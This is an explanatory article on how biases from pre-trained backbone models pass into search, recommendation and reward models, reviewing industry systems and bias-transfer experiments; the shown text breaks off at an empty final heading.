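# Bias inherited from backbone models in search and recommendation systems: how it passes, how it is detected and how it is corrected

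## What a backbone is and how search and recommendation models are built on it

Inherited bias in a search or recommendation system is a systematic skew that comes from the general-purpose model the system is built on. The problem is fairly new because, for a long time, a company that wanted to rank job adverts or films trained a model for that one purpose on its own records. Many companies now adapt a large language model (LLM) already trained on a vast amount of text. This general model is called the backbone, or base model. The adapted model inherits its associations about women, regional newspapers or famous brands, and the practical question is how much of that remains in the results people get.

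### From backbone to task model

A backbone gets its abilities from pre-training. A language model is pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that the correct tokens become more probable. Nobody selects which regularities the model learns. The weights come to reflect grammar, geography and the habit of calling doctors "he" because all of these help with prediction.

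In their survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) use "foundation model" for a large pre-trained network that people can adapt to many uses. They write that such models acquire biases from their training data and that these can spread to applications, but they acknowledge that the field poorly understands the sources and effects of those biases.

Engineers can adapt a backbone in several ways. Fine-tuning continues training the existing weights on a much smaller set of task examples, such as queries paired with the documents people clicked. Continued pre-training still trains the model to predict the next token, but on different text, such as product descriptions or viewing histories. Engineers can also attach a new output layer, or leave the weights unchanged and write a prompt. When a company adapts a backbone to a family of tasks and reuses the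 result across many products, that result is a task-specific foundation model. A skew in that model can affect all of those products at once.

### Dense retrievers

Large systems usually work in two stages. Retrieval narrows a huge collection to perhaps a thousand candidates, and ranking puts those in order. An LLM is too slow to read every document at every request, so engineers run each document through it in advance and store an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Similar texts have embeddings that lie close together. A dense retriever ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's. For example, Hutchinson (2026) reports in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* that LinkedIn's Profile Relevance model uses LLM-generated embeddings to suggest posts from people a user does not follow.

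Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models*, built their retrieval model on a 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3, Meta's openly available language model. They wrote a text description of each post and each member, including the member's profile details and the posts the member had engaged with, and ran both texts through the same network. They dropped the step that turns Llama's internal numbers into a guess at the next token, and instead averaged those numbers over all the tokens to get one embedding of 3,072 numbers per text. The similarity *s* of a member and a post is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it cannot exceed 1.

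Fine-tuning then reshapes these embeddings with a contrastive loss, a penalty that shrinks as matching pairs move together and other pairs move apart. The usual form, InfoNCE, is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s(m,p^{+})/\tau)}{\exp(s(m,p^{+})/\tau) + \sum_j \exp(s(m,p_j^{-})/\tau)}$$

where *m* is the member's embedding, *p*⁺ is a positive, each *p*⁻ is a negative, and the temperature τ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. A positive is a post on which the member acted, by commenting or reposting or lingering. Easy negatives are posts that happen to sit in the same training batch because of other members. Hard negatives are posts that LinkedIn showed to this member and the member ignored. Adding two hard negatives per member raised the retriever's accuracy by 3.6%.

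For example, with τ = 0.1, a positive at similarity 0.8, and negatives at 0.6 and 0.1, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the 0.8 and 0.6 are swapped, so that the ignored post is closer than the welcome one, the loss rises to 2.13. The negative at 0.1 hardly affects either loss.

Bias from pre-training can remain after training on click data, because the loss strongly affects the distances between items compared in the training pairs and only weakly affects other distances. If nothing in the click data compares a post by a nurse called Mary with one by a nurse called Mark, the distance between them from pre-training may well remain. It may also change, since all the embeddings come from the same weights and training on other pairs can move these two as well, so the distance has to be measured after training.

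At LinkedIn, roughly half of the retriever's improvement over random choice was present before the model had trained on any LinkedIn clicks. Ramanujam and colleagues measured recall at 10, the share of the posts favoured by LinkedIn's final ranking model that the retriever also put in its top ten. Random choice scored 0.07, Llama 3 without fine-tuning scored 0.24, and the model fine-tuned with InfoNCE scored 0.42.

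### Rerankers and other scorers

A ranking model has fewer candidates to deal with and can afford a closer reading. In a typical reranker, the query and one document go through the backbone together as a single text. A new output layer then turns the resulting internal vector *h* into one number, *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, and the system sorts by that number. Fine-tuning on judged or clicked examples sets *w* and *b* and normally adjusts the backbone's weights too. On a model the size of LinkedIn's retriever, such a layer would add 3,073 new numbers to about 3 billion old ones. (Reward models, which score chatbot answers as people would, have the same build.)

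In August 2026, Netflix engineers described GenRec, a ranker that extends this design to a whole catalogue (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, *GenRec*, 2026). They train it in two phases. Phase 1 adapts an open-source LLM to Netflix's titles and members, and Phase 2, which Netflix repeats more often, trains the adapted model for ranking. The model takes a member's history, country and device as text. The backbone condenses this text into one vector, and a scoring head combines that vector with a learned embedding for each title, so a single pass scores every title Netflix offers.

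Netflix keeps the backbone's architecture and starts training from its weights. During Phase 2 it continues to train the model on text prediction alongside the ranking loss, partly to preserve its language ability. It replaces the backbone's output, so the live ranker generates no text. Starting from the Phase 1 model instead of an off-the-shelf LLM improved offline ranking scores by 10–20%.

LinkedIn's 360Brew stays closer to an ordinary language model. It has 150 billion parameters, and a small team built it over nine months as a pre-production system for many ranking and recommendation tasks. It keeps the text interface, with the task, the member's behaviour and the member's connections all described in words, so a product team can set up a new ranking task by writing a prompt, without further training. 360Brew is meant to replace mainly hand-made features and the many interdependent models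 that produce them. A model this size is expensive to run, and in their conference talk *360Brew*, Firooz and Sanjabi (2025) explain how they gradually compressed it to make it practical.

### Generative recommenders

A generative recommender writes out its recommendations. Language models write words, so they need a way to refer to each of YouTube's billions of videos. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) gives each video a short code, called a Semantic ID, and trains a language model to produce these codes.

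To make a code, an encoder compresses several embeddings of the video's content into one vector. The procedure finds the nearest entry in a codebook of 2,048 reference vectors and records its number. It then subtracts that entry from the vector, looks up the remainder in a second codebook half the size, and continues in the same way at each further level. The recorded numbers form the code. A contrastive term also draws together videos that people tend to watch in the same sessions, so audience behaviour shapes the codes before the language model is involved.

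The engineers then add the codes to the vocabulary of a model from Google's Gemini 1.5 family and continue its pre-training on about 260 billion tokens. Half of the examples are viewing histories. The other half pair codes with titles, descriptions, captions and some synthetic text. Finally, they fine-tune the model to produce the code of the video that a user clicked, using a hand-crafted reward to give some clicks more weight. PLUM starts from Gemini's weights and keeps its next-token prediction, but drops the large table of item embeddings used by YouTube's earlier retriever. The neural network itself made up 0.4% of the parameters in that older model, compared with 90% in PLUM.

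He and colleagues also ran an experiment that is relevant to inheritance, though they used it to measure accuracy. They trained the same architecture from Gemini's weights and from random ones. Starting from Gemini's weights raised recall from 0.19 to 0.23 without continued pre-training, and from 0.27 to 0.28 with it.

Much of the backbone evidently survived continued pre-training on 260 billion tokens of YouTube data. When given a video's code, the Gemini-based model could still complete sentences about the video sensibly, while the version that started from random weights struggled to form a coherent phrase. Recall was a poor way to detect what remained of the backbone, and two models with nearly equal recall can still favour quite different videos.

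### What counts as bias

An unhelpful recommendation need not be a biased one. A job search that misplaces good candidates at random is inaccurate, and over many searches its mistakes fall on everyone alike. If it places women a little lower than equally suitable men every time, the mistakes add up, and that is bias: a systematic skew for or against certain groups, viewpoints, items or sources. Yang and colleagues offer one way to make this exact. Let *f* be the model, *S* a score computed from its output, and *X* the inputs that concern group *A* or group *B*. The model is fair to the two groups on that score if

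$$\mathbb{E}[S(f(X_A))] = \mathbb{E}[S(f(X_B))]$$

that is, if the averages match. They note that other definitions are reasonable too. Equal averages would be an odd demand where one group's documents really do answer the query better.

Accuracy figures can miss bias, or even count it as accuracy. LinkedIn's retriever was evaluated by how well it agreed with LinkedIn's existing ranker, so if that ranker was biased against some kinds of author, a retriever with the same bias would score higher.

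A bias in the adapted system is inherited if it would differ with a different backbone and everything else the same. Suppose a recipe site builds its search on a backbone whose pre-training text was mostly American, and "wedding food" brings up mostly American dishes. If the site swaps the backbone but keeps the same recipes and click records, and the bias changes, then it was inherited. The output of one system isn't enough to establish this, because the definition compares two. An induced bias comes from the adaptation data or the training objective. If the site had collected all its clicks in December, roasts would rank too high in July with any backbone.

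Researchers also distinguish types of bias by where they measure them. Intrinsic bias is in the model itself, before anyone applies it to a task, such as an embedding of "nurse" that lies nearer to "she" than to "he". Extrinsic bias appears in the results of a task, as when a hospital's recruitment search puts male nurses on the second page. Intrinsic and extrinsic bias scores often disagree.

### What the builders report

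He and colleagues report no evaluation of bias between groups of people for PLUM. Their closest measure is "effective vocabulary size", the number of different videos that make up 95% of what the system shows. PLUM's was 2.6 times the older model's for long videos and 13 times for YouTube's short ones. This benefits the less-watched part of the catalogue as a whole, but the figure does not measure whose videos gained.

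Li and colleagues name "exposure fairness across content types" (films, games, live events and the like) among the business aims behind GenRec's reward signals. They publish no measurement of whether that aim was met and report no test across groups of members. Ramanujam and colleagues also include no bias evaluation for the LinkedIn retriever, although they do report separate results for members with few connections, who gained the most.

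Outsiders can sometimes measure extrinsic bias. Behzad, Devic and colleagues, in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, collected the rankings that LinkedIn's candidate search tool returned for a wide range of occupations, inferred the candidates' gender and race, and checked the order for skew. An audit like this cannot show whether a backbone caused any bias it finds, because the auditors cannot swap the backbone.

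### Where bias can enter

The three systems and LinkedIn's retriever between them show seven places where a skew can get in.

- The backbone's weights. Li and colleagues say that off-the-shelf LLMs over-recommend globally popular titles, and such a model has had no training on Netflix's viewing records that could explain it.
- Data that another model generated. PLUM's continued pre-training includes synthetic text. At LinkedIn, according to *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026), an LLM-based evaluator supervises both retrieval and ranking for job and people search, and the ranker learns from several teacher models. A teacher's preferences can reach a system that contains none of the teacher's weights.
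- The task data. LinkedIn's training examples come from feed logs, so a post that the older system never showed to anyone cannot appear among them, even as a negative.
- The training objective. Li and colleagues warn that training on raw viewing sequences could favour binge-watching over discovery, or videos over games. Their reward weights push against this, and any such weighting builds in preferences of its own.
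- The document collection or catalogue. Yang and colleagues point to Wikipedia's articles on US presidents, all of whom have been men. The most even-handed retriever can return only what the collection holds.
- The prompt. LinkedIn's retriever takes in each member's name, location and languages as text. None of these is a field marked "gender" or "ethnicity", but a backbone that has been through billions of sentences with names in them may hold associations with both.
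- User feedback. Ramanujam and colleagues found that their first embeddings ignored how popular a post was, since a raw view count is just another string of digits to a language model. They added popularity as a percentage and shortened the posts' text, and the correlation between popularity and similarity score rose from about zero to 0.12. Recall improved too. LinkedIn refreshes a post's embedding within 30 minutes of new interactions, so a post that gets attention early can score higher, reach more members and collect more attention, whatever backbone lies underneath.

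## Experiments on whether bias survives fine-tuning and prompting

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that backbones reliably pass on their biases. If it is true, the few companies that make backbones could fix the problem for everybody. If it is false, a company building a search engine would do better to work on its own task data. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that stereotypes in a backbone carry over into the fine-tuned model and do harm there, so changing the backbone's bias should change the product's. The weaker form is that the backbone determines most of the harm. This could be false even if a product inherits some bias, for example if the backbone accounted for a fifth of the bias in a job search.

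### Fine-tuned text classifiers

Steed and colleagues used RoBERTa, a masked language model with 125 million weights. Masked language models learn by filling in words blanked out of text, while causal language models, such as Llama and those behind most chatbots, learn by predicting the next token. The researchers gave RoBERTa a new output layer and fine-tuned it on two tasks.

In the first task, the model had to work out a person's occupation, out of 28, from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The dataset held more than 400,000 biographies. The true positive rate (TPR) for surgeons is the share of surgeons' biographies that the classifier labels "surgeon", and the extrinsic bias for an occupation *y* is the ratio

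$$\text{TPB}_y = \frac{\text{TPR}_{y,\,\text{she}}}{\text{TPR}_{y,\,\text{he}}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the classifier more often fails to recognise people whose biographies had used "she". In the second task, the model classified almost 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or harmless. The measure of bias here was the rate of false alarms on comments that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

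They measured intrinsic bias before fine-tuning. For occupations, they compared the probabilities RoBERTa assigned to "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse", after correcting for how likely it was to predict each pronoun in general. For identity terms, they had it complete sentences such as "Muslim people are ___" and scored the 20 most likely words for negative sentiment.

Intrinsic and extrinsic bias had a correlation of 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. These correlations are consistent with the hypothesis but don't establish it, because stereotypes about surgeons are common both in the web text used for pre-training and in online biographies. The two biases could match for that reason alone, even if fine-tuning had erased everything the backbone had learned.

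So Steed and colleagues altered the backbone and fine-tuned it again. In one version they replaced all the pre-trained weights with random ones. In others they added random noise to the embedding matrix, the table that holds a vector for each token. They also applied SentDebias, a method that estimates the directions *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ along which gender varies in the embeddings, and subtracts the part of each embedding *h* that lies along them:

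$$\hat{h} = h - \gamma \sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle h, v_j \rangle\, v_j$$

Standard SentDebias uses γ = 1, and they also tried much larger and negative values.

In the clearest test, random weights destroyed the pattern of intrinsic bias (its correlation with the original was −0.08), but the pattern of bias after fine-tuning hardly changed in the occupation task, with a correlation of 0.93. Accuracy fell only from 86% to 80%. The randomized network learned the bias against female surgeons from the biographies alone. Most of this bias therefore came from the task data and would have appeared with any backbone.

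SentDebias also made little difference. The classifier remained 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". This is weaker evidence, because even the strongest setting left the pattern of intrinsic bias largely unchanged (a correlation of 0.87 with the original). In the toxicity task, the random-weight version matched the original less closely (a correlation of 0.64) and its median bias was a little lower, but the worst biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink. It was also much less accurate than the original, at 67% compared with 94%.

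### What the regression explains

To compare the two sources of bias directly, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression across all the versions of the model:

$$\log \text{TPB}_{m,y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{PRB}_{m,y,s} + \beta_2\,\pi_y + f_s + c_m$$

PRB is the intrinsic bias of model version *m* for occupation *y*, measured with sentence template *s*. π is the share of that occupation's biographies in the task data that use "she", and the last two terms account for general differences between templates and between versions. Under the strong hypothesis, β₁ should be larger than β₂, but it was far smaller. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the TPR ratio. A reduction in intrinsic bias as large as the one SentDebias produced for nurses was associated with a 0.5% change in the ratio.

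For occupations, the task data explain the raw correlation between intrinsic bias and bias after fine-tuning. In the unmodified RoBERTa, the coefficient on intrinsic bias was 0.043 when it was the only predictor, and it fell to −0.068 once the regression included the share of "she" biographies. The correlation had been positive because the pre-training text and the task data share stereotypes.

Steed and colleagues draw the same conclusion for toxicity, but their figures don't support it in that case. Adding the share of toxic mentions to the regression moved the coefficient on intrinsic bias only from 0.569 to 0.568. The task data explained more of the variation in false alarms than the backbone did. But RoBERTa's negative associations with an identity term still predicted false alarms about that term, and the task data, at least as measured here, did not explain why.

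### When cleaning the task data fails

Steed and colleagues found that balancing the task data barely changed the bias, although it should help if those data matter most. They discarded biographies until each occupation had equal numbers with "she" and "he", and the patterns of bias before and after had a correlation of 0.94. In the toxicity task, they removed all mentions of identity terms. They trained models with and without these mentions, starting from either pre-trained or random weights, which gives four combinations. The table shows how closely each one's pattern of false alarms matched that of the ordinary fine-tuned model.

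| Starting weights | Full task data | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1 (the baseline) | 0.93 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Either source was enough to produce much of the pattern. With random weights, the classifier learned the usual bias from a small number of comments mentioning "gay". With pre-trained weights, it labelled the single word "gay" as toxic without needing any such comments. The pattern disappeared only when both sources were removed. When two causes are each sufficient, an experiment that removes one at a time will seem to show no effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the removed cause never mattered.

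The failure to fix the occupation task by balancing is weaker evidence about the backbone. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) describes a similar failure with a larger RoBERTa. Reweighting the task data to weaken misleading links between words and labels left strong evidence of bias on two of three datasets. This bias need not come from pre-training, because LSTMs, an older kind of network, were also biased when trained from scratch on the reweighted data. They were biased even on the third dataset, where the pre-trained models were not. Balancing counts can leave other differences in the text. For example, a set of biographies may include equal numbers of male and female nurses but describe them in different words.

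### Planted biases in image models

Nobody knows exactly which associations RoBERTa took from its pre-training text. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, avoided this difficulty by planting biases of their own in image classifiers. They begin with a simple case that shows why a bias might survive. Suppose a classifier scores an input *x* by *w*·*x*, where *w* is its list of weights. Each step of fine-tuning on an example *x*ᵢ with label *y*ᵢ changes the weights by

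$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\big(\sigma(w \cdot x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i$$

where σ squashes the score into a probability and η is the step size. Every change is a multiple of some training example. If the backbone is sensitive to a direction *v* that is perpendicular to all the examples, *v*·*w* never changes, however long the training lasts. The task data cannot correct a bias about something they do not contain. In a deep network the layers interact and the guarantee no longer holds, but the experiments gave much the same result.

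Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of the dog photos in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and pre-trained a model on it. Then they fine-tuned the model on other image tasks that had no yellow squares. To measure what survived, they added the square to test images and counted how often it turned a right answer into a wrong one:

$$\text{ASR} = P\big[\,C(T(x)) \neq y \;\big|\; C(x) = y\,\big]$$

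Here *C* is the classifier and *T* adds the square. The bias survived on every target task. It was stronger when the network was frozen and only the last layer was retrained than when all the layers were retrained. Surprisingly, the number of dog photos with the square made no clear difference to how much bias transferred.

Spreading yellow squares evenly across the task images, so that the square no longer predicted anything, cancelled the bias when all layers were trained but not when the network was frozen.

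A yellow square is an artificial bias, so the study repeated the test with age and gender. It used a model pre-trained on celebrity photos chosen so that most of the men were old and most of the women young. After its last layer was retrained on a set balanced for both, the model still tended to label men "old" and women "young". Biases already present in ImageNet also survived fine-tuning. A model pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to sort small pictures of animals and vehicles reacted to a round yellow shape, which it had learned from ImageNet's tennis ball category. A model trained from scratch on the same small pictures did not react to the shape. The two models differed only in pre-training, so this bias is inherited in the strict sense.

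These findings are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues. The biographies in their study were full of stereotypes about surgeons, so the classifier would have learned them whichever backbone it used. The small pictures contained no information about tennis balls, so fine-tuning on them did not correct whatever the backbone had learned about tennis balls.

### Bias transfer in CLIP

CLIP is a family of models that place images and texts in one embedding space, so that a photo lies close to a caption that fits it. Many chatbots that accept pictures use a CLIP model as their image backbone. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They joined each one to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained each combined system to caption images and answer questions about them. If bias transferred,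 the more biased CLIP models should have produced the more biased systems.

None of the study's 28 rank correlations, which covered several measures of bias and attributes such as gender and skin tone, was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (*p* = 0.06). With only ten models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate amount of transfer.

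Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the systems converging during training. They kept the weights of both CLIP and Phi-3 frozen and trained only a small connector between them. Each connector learns to turn its CLIP model's embeddings into input that Phi-3 can use, and because Phi-3 never changes, all ten connectors are trained towards the same target. To check for convergence, they measured how similar each model's embeddings were for every pair of images in a test set, then compared these similarities between models. Average agreement rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after it. Convergence probably weakened the effect of the backbone. But agreement was already 0.940 among CLIP models whose biases differed, so systems with an agreement of 0.994 could still differ in a way that matters to one group.

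The correlation across the ten systems also cannot detect bias from Phi-3, one of the two backbones, because all ten contained it and any bias it introduced would affect them alike.

Ramos and colleagues also found that a single bias score describes a CLIP model poorly. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over a whole set of images was the most biased on pictures with guitars. A company that chose the backbone with the best overall score for its music shop might therefore get one that is highly biased on the shop's images.

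### Prompted language models

All of these experiments involved training new weights. Prompting does not, so inheritance seems hard to avoid. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Bias after Prompting*, using Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3. They mostly used the instruction-tuned versions, which had already been trained further to follow requests.

Their main test set, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun, along the lines of "The mechanic phoned the receptionist because she was late." The model has to decide whom the pronoun refers to. In half of the sentences only one answer is possible, and in the other half both are. The selection bias for an occupation *o* is

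$$b_o = P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{male pronoun}) - P(\text{model picks } o \mid \text{female pronoun})$$

If a model picks the mechanic in 80% of the sentences with a male pronoun and 30% of those with a female one, the mechanic's score, *b*ₒ, is +50 percentage points. The aggregate bias is the average of |*b*ₒ| over 40 occupations. Taking absolute values prevents positive scores for male-leaning occupations, such as mechanic, from cancelling out negative scores for female-leaning ones, such as nurse.

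Sivakumar and colleagues took this measurement twice, once from the model's probabilities for continuing a text (the intrinsic reading) and once from its answers to a multiple-choice question (the prompted reading). They posed the question either on its own (zero-shot) or after a few worked examples (few-shot). Using one measure for both readings avoids the mismatch between bias metrics that had confused earlier studies. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or higher in all four models. In the smaller Llama, the correlation stayed at or above 0.90 even with up to 100 examples in the prompt, including ones that went against the stereotypes.

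They also tested one model on questions about other groups. The correlations were at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, but only 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation. They calculated the correlation for age over just two classes, old and not old, with five runs of each. Points in two tight clusters almost always give a correlation close to 1 or −1, so 0.98 shows little more than that the bias kept its direction.

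### What a high correlation leaves open

Prompting changes no weights, so the intrinsic and prompted scores measure the same model, and it would be odd if they were unrelated. Sivakumar and colleagues state that they make no causal claim, and their data could hardly support one. All four models associate occupations with the gender that predominates in them in the US workforce, such as carpenters with men and nurses with women. Falcon's intrinsic scores would probably correlate well with Mistral's prompted scores, though neither model is built on the other. A shared stereotype is enough to produce the correlation, as it was with RoBERTa and the biographies.

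The correlation also measures only the pattern of the bias, not its size. In Llama 3 70B, aggregate bias fell from 22.0% in the intrinsic measurement to 9.9% in the zero-shot one, while the correlation was 0.94. If every occupation's score had shrunk to 45% of its intrinsic value, the correlation would have been 1. The study would then have recorded complete transfer, even though users of the prompted model would have encountered less than half the bias. Some of the fall may come from the question format, which offered "Unknown" as a third answer, since a model that always answers "Unknown" has no selection bias.

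An earlier paper by the same team, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), tested Llama 3 8B with two opposing prompts. One told the model to promote gender equality, and the other told it to choose the answer that "embraces misogyny and gender bias". Aggregate bias was 25.8% with the first prompt and 32.8% with the second, and the correlations with intrinsic bias were 0.96 and 0.97.

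Sivakumar and colleagues then tried a range of debiasing prompts and concluded that none works consistently across models, tasks and groups. The table gives aggregate bias and the correlation with intrinsic bias for two of the models, without worked examples. (The other two make poor baselines. In both papers the zero-shot results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral are identical in every column, evidently through a copying slip.)

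| Prompt | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 9.9%, 0.94 | 28.2%, 0.97 |
| Instruction to promote gender equality | 11.8%, 0.94 | 29.7%, 0.98 |
| Self-debiasing through explanation | 9.0%, 0.92 | 30.9%, 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original terms | 6.0%, 0.88 | 18.0%, 0.93 |
| Counter-stereotypes, such as "all drummers are women" | 29.0%, −0.80 | 15.5%, 0.87 |

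Asking for fairness made both models slightly worse. The placeholder method cut bias by more than a third in both, far more than its correlations suggest. It also brought bias in Llama 3 8B down to 5.7%, compared with about 29% when the prompt opened with an irrelevant sentence such as "all people are alive". However, it reduced Falcon's accuracy on the unambiguous sentences from 93% to 77%. In the larger Llama, the counter-stereotypes reversed the correlation and tripled the bias, because the model had become prejudiced in the other direction.

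The claim that debiasing prompts are unreliable holds up, but the correlations are a poor way to tell which prompts help. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) likewise warn of a "false prosperity" in this work and call for researchers to rethink how they measure bias.

Two smaller experiments in *Bias after Prompting* come closer to testing inheritance because they alter the model. In the first, Sivakumar and colleagues compared raw backbones with their instruction-tuned versions. Although training had changed the weights, the bias patterns matched almost perfectly (0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon). Aggregate bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and by only 1.5 points in Falcon. The second experiment targeted attention heads, small components that control which words influence one another. The researchers replaced the output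 of each of the ten most biased heads in Mistral with its average, and intrinsic bias fell from 34% to 27%. They did not report whether prompted bias also fell, which would have tested transfer.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the amount and content of the task data. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained one image backbone to tell men from women, which gave it a strong gender bias, and three control backbones to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each backbone to detect 11 other features in celebrity photos, using 1,024 images per feature. The gendered backbone led to more bias than the controls for four features, including earrings and bags under the eyes, but not for the other seven. Models inherited more bias when the feature was hard to see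 and when it was closely tied to gender in the task data, because gender was then a convenient shortcut.

Fine-tuning on more images removed the difference in bias between the gendered backbone and the control, after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Any bias induced by the task data remained, but small changes to those data reduced it considerably. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. Raising this share to 30% cut the gap in false alarms between men and women from 0.46 to 0.27 with no loss of performance, and raising it to 40% cut the gap to 0.05 with a slight loss.

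This seems to contradict the failure of balancing in the occupation task. Balancing most likely failed there for the reason Steed and colleagues give, which is that equalizing the number of biographies does not change the wording of each one. More data does not always help either. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) compared gender associations in six image backbones before and after fine-tuning, and found that larger task datasets were more likely to add new associations.

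Whether a bias survives also depends on how much the weights change during fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more stubborn biases because they froze most of the network. That explains part of the difference, but the yellow square also survived full fine-tuning when the task images contained no yellow squares. Retraining every layer makes it possible to correct a bias, but the task data must still supply examples that correct it. The CLIP study shows that even a frozen backbone does not always pass on its bias, since the layers trained on top of it may discard what made it distinctive.

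The type of model is the hardest factor to judge. RoBERTa is a small masked model that was fine-tuned, while the models in *Bias after Prompting* are large causal models that were prompted. Any of these differences could explain why one study found little transfer and the other a great deal. Sivakumar and colleagues mention earlier work that found no transfer in fine-tuned models of either type. This suggests that fine-tuning matters more than the type of model, though mismatched metrics may have hidden transfer in that earlier work. Steed and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Jin and colleagues reduced bias in later tasks by debiasing a model before fine-tuning. A cleaner test would fine-tune two copies of one large causal model that differed only in their initial bias.

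For search and recommendation, the choice of measure may matter most. Nearly all of these experiments used classification or multiple-choice questions, where a slight skew often leaves the answer unchanged. A ranker sorts by score, and many candidates for a job have nearly equal scores. If fine-tuning shrinks a bias toward men to a tenth of its size without reversing it, a classifier may look almost fair, but a ranker can still place a man above a woman when the two are otherwise tied.

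## How preferences pass through starting weights and generated data

Reward models output a score, as rankers do, so they are a closer guide to search than classifiers are. Companies use them to train chatbots by scoring the chatbot's answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are supposed to reflect what people prefer, but Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models trained on the same human judgements often disagree, in a way that depends on the backbone, the language model each started from.

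### How a reward model is made

Engineers usually start from an instruction-tuned language model and give it a single-number output, as in a reranker. The model reads a prompt *x* together with an answer *y* and produces the score *r*(*x*, *y*). The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. As Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, training typically relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that people will prefer one answer to the other. For a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, the loss is

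$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the preferred answer scores two points more than the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points less, the loss is 2.13. These figures match the earlier example of LinkedIn's retriever because, with a single negative, the contrastive loss becomes the Bradley-Terry loss, with similarity divided by temperature in place of the reward.

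The loss depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt. As with LinkedIn's retriever, training does not directly correct the backbone's preferences about anything absent from the training pairs, so those preferences may remain.

### What public reward models score highly

Reward models' preferences are easier to survey than a chatbot's because a reward model can score any answer, while a chatbot writes one at a time. Christian, Kirk and colleagues had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies held about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma. One developer had trained reward models on both backbones with the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based one scored variants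 of "Freedom" highest. Across all ten models, the choice of backbone accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens.

In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues measured this difference systematically in ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. They used 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes of wording such as "of all time" or "in a single word". They then checked where each model ranked the words in a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. The dictionary lists words of agency, which concern individual goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friends").

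When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was moderate (Cohen's *d* = 0.40 to 0.43), with the two groups' averages about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart. If the ranks were normally distributed, a randomly chosen ranking from the Llama group would place agency words higher than one from the Gemma group about 61% of the time.

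Llama-based models favor agency words, such as "freedom", only relative to Gemma-based models. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included five communion words, such as "love" and "friendship", and no agency words. Those of a Llama-based model included 2.3 agency words, but still more communion words, at 3.7.

The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which suggests that the models were not simply scoring "love" highly after any prompt. The study also tested a dictionary of moral terms, for which the rankings mostly did not reverse. Llama-based models ranked words of authority higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words of loyalty and sanctity higher, whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. Those differences may reflect a general tendency to score certain words highly more than they reflect values.

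Comparing public models can't establish that the backbone is responsible for the differences between Gemma-based and Llama-based models, because their developers used different data and methods. The models also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference to the backbones

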